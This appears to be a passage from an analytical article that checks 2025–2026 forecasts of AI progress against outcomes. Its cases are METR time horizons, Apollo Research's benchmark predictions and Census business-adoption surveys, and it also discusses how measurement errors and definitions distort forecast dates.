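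The result could also change before the year ends. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 27 hours on 20 November would reach 32 hours around 17 December, although METR might not test a new model that quickly.

The respondents had foreseen some of this difficulty. Their forecasts applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable number at the end of 2026, and they gave about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

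### Apollo's benchmark forecasts

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models, then used one of the better ones to predict scores on three benchmarks. The researchers extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score.

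The low-elicitation forecasts assume simple tools and prompts. The high-elicitation ones are based on the best scores that anyone had published.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | a little over 80% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none | above 1 |

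The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too high, and the other forecasts were too low. The Cybench result came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, or 82%. An S-shaped curve through Apollo's forecasts of 66% in January and 90% in December 2026 reaches 82% in early July, about seven months after the actual result.

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. Apollo Research expected models to reach that score around December 2026, but the best ones had already passed it by January. That is within the forecast's 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have fitted. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the forecast assumed low elicitation and the best scores may have come from better tools and prompts.

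Apollo had identified the likely cause of its errors in advance. Almost all its data came from models that didn't do long reasoning before answering, and some of the researchers thought this made the estimates too conservative.

The forecasts also depend heavily on accurate measurement of current models. Apollo expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. Both dates use the same projection of Elo ratings, so the 22-month gap comes from different estimates of how well a model with a given rating can perform. Researchers could investigate that using existing models. OpenAI had reported 72% for o3 in December 2024, well above the low-elicitation forecast for a date more than a year later.

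### What businesses expected of themselves

The Census survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, so researchers can compare these predictions with the use businesses report six months later. Highfill and Samuels made this comparison for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption was slower than businesses expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of their paper, reports that predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

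An error of two percentage points is small when a fifth of businesses use AI, but it would have been more than half the total in 2023. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of that year, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, the share would have reached about 4.6% under the forecast, and it actually reached 4.2%. The forecast was off by less than half a percentage point, but businesses had expected nearly twice as much growth as occurred.

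Later predictions were better even by this stricter standard. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The rate was about 18% when the prediction was made, so a forecast of no change would have been about three points too low.

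These figures compare shares of businesses, so they don't show whether individual firms predicted correctly. If one firm plans to adopt AI and doesn't, and another adopts it without planning to, the two errors cancel in the overall share.

We can't score the predictions that businesses made in the six months before November 2025, because the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use before they fell due. If 12% of businesses had said in September that they would be using AI by March, that figure would look much too low beside the 17% to 20% measured that winter, even if it were exactly right for the original question. The second change of wording creates the same problem for recent predictions. Up to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. By 1 November, 25.0% said they used "Super Intelligence". The latest predictions appear to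 have been at least two points too low, but the new wording may account for some of the gap.

Firms seem to know less about what AI will do for them. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later changes in their industries' output and productivity. Productivity grew relatively quickly in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products. But they found no significant fall in labour's contribution to growth where firms had wanted to automate labour. These are industry averages, so they could easily hide effects at the firms that used AI.

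### Whether the present is harder to establish

METR's staff could answer a two-question poll in minutes, but METR needed a new set of tasks to find out the answer. The latest update listed on METR's time-horizon page is from May 2026, and the page gives no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Forecasts are quicker to make than measurements, but not necessarily more accurate. A forecast that multiplies a current level by a growth factor includes any error in both. Forecasters don't always allow for this. If we assume a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, Cotra's January percentiles imply a 95% range of about 8 to 77 hours for the longest horizon in December. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, a model it had already tested, was 5 to 66 hours. Cotra's range was slightly narrower in proportion, even though she was forecasting the horizon of a model that didn't yet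 exist.

For business adoption too, choosing the wrong survey leads to a far larger error than businesses made in their own forecasts. Businesses predicted the Census figure six months ahead to within about two percentage points, while surveys of use in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, partly because they counted different things.

Cotra's earlier revenue forecast shows how a poor baseline can spoil a reasonable estimate of growth. In December 2024 she predicted that the three companies' yearly revenue would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.5 billion. She later heard that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which would have given $24 billion with her growth factor of 3.8. On a logarithmic scale, the wrong starting figure would account for about 60% of her error.

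Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several prominent researchers who expect extreme developments within a year or two, and traces much of the new alarm to METR's largely redacted assessment of Anthropic. Cotra is also alarmed, but she agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence" about the present.

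### How an error in the level moves a date

Suppose a benchmark overstates what AI can do in real work by a factor of k. Then

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(real horizon) + log₂ k

If k stays constant, the growth rate is unaffected, and the real horizon reaches any target log₂ k doublings after the measured one.

Naam finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, or about five doublings. That delays every forecast date by 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, but by 35 months if each takes seven. The same error causes a shorter delay when progress is fast, so Naam can argue that benchmarks badly overstate AI's abilities while accepting that exponential growth soon makes up such differences. Even a 100-fold error is fewer than seven doublings, or two years at the faster rate.

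More importantly, he claims the gap is growing. If k grows too, the measured growth rate is the sum of the real rate and the rate at which the error grows, so the forecaster gets both the level and the growth rate wrong. The table shows how long the 80% horizon would take to reach 167 hours, a month of work, if the measured horizon starts at 8.8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Real horizon doubles every | Wait for a one-month horizon |
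|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 15 months |
| Stays at 33-fold | 3.6 months | 33 months |
| Starts at 33-fold, doubles every 13 months | 5 months | 46 months |
| Starts at 33-fold, doubles every 4.4 months | 19 months | nearly 15 years |

The last two rows use the growth rates we calculated from OpenAI's logs at 50% and 80% success, so the choice between these rates matters more than the size of the gap today. The 15-year figure is hard to believe as a forecast because the benchmark horizon would by then be hundreds of billions of years, and at least one of the trends would have to change long before that. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a month of real work would learn more from measuring the gap again in six months than from measuring it once very precisely.

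The time horizon could also become a less consistent measure of ability. Cotra suggested in March that very long tasks may be easier than their length implies, because a project of several months can usually be split into pieces that take a few weeks each. If agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks can also divide larger projects among themselves, the time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. But dividing projects this way would make k grow in exactly the range where the forecasts now matter most.

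### The case against starting from the present

These calculations start from the present. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that this is a mistake for forecasts more than a few years ahead. He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but if every model scores near zero on a task, there is no useful trend to extend. He expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from such tasks, so a forecaster who relies on trends will leave out most of those gains and predict too little.

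Erdil criticizes assessments of AI's potential that consider only what it can do at the time. A table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect 20% of tasks and that 23% of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. A productivity gain of about 18% on those tasks then adds roughly 0.8% to output. Each of these inputs describes the AI of the time. If AI could affect all tasks instead of a fifth of them, and nothing else changed, the estimate would be five times as large.

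Erdil instead reasons from the human brain, which proves that its abilities are possible with limited resources. He thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match it, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, and he expects that total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale up to 10⁴⁵, that growth gives about a 20% chance of finding it. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

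This method's one advantage is that it hardly depends on measuring the present. The amount of computing developers used in the past is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but moving from one end of that range to the other changes the result only from 16% to 20%. Its weakness is that it assumes every power of ten is equally likely, which no measurement supports. It also could not have predicted what AI would be able to do in December 2026.

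The four cases partly support Erdil's argument. He expects extrapolation to work over about a year for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and most of the cases fit that description. Extrapolation worked reasonably well for METR's time horizon and for business adoption. Cotra's mathematics forecast fits his argument best, because she took AI's inability to do something in January as a sign that it probably couldn't do it in December. Erdil had also argued that scientific reasoning would be automated relatively early, since evolution gave people much better algorithms for seeing and moving than for science. Apollo's low forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with his warning about new training methods.

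Forecasts based on trends can be wrong even for tasks that AI can already do. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict time horizons of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

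But the errors haven't all gone in the direction Erdil predicts. Apollo's main SWE-bench forecast was too high, as were most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 and businesses' early predictions about their own AI use. Erdil's argument is a strong reason not to treat a list of what AI can't do as a forecast, but a much weaker reason to raise every forecast that starts from a measured trend.

### What forecasting can't fix

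A good record over one year may not carry over to longer forecasts. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that people who practise on short-range questions may learn to expect slow change, which would hurt them on questions about the 2030s. Forecasters also get few chances to learn from their mistakes on long-range questions. METR's staff can compare their poll with the result after a year, but someone forecasting 2040 has to wait until then. Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, would be answered too late for the answer to be useful.

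He also thinks that in AI, the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has considered. Few people foresaw the rise of large language models, and people can't favour an explanation they haven't thought of, however carefully they weigh probabilities. Apollo's researchers knew that reasoning models might upset their forecast, but someone writing in 2016 would have had no such warning about programming or mathematics.

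Definitions cause problems even in short-term forecasts. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI, and the same poll got two different scores on the time horizon, a measure that looks much more precise. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, which takes more work but depends less on any single definition. For the time horizon, that could mean asking separately about METR's old tasks, its new ones and the work in company logs, and agreeing on what happens if METR replaces a task suite.

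His other complaint is that most AI forecasts aren't tied to a decision. Cotra's forecasts and METR's poll were meant to improve general understanding, and nobody had committed to act differently at 16 hours or at 32. A company or government that had done so would have needed to say in advance whose tasks would count. Sempere still doubts that the alternatives, such as deferring to prominent thinkers, are better.
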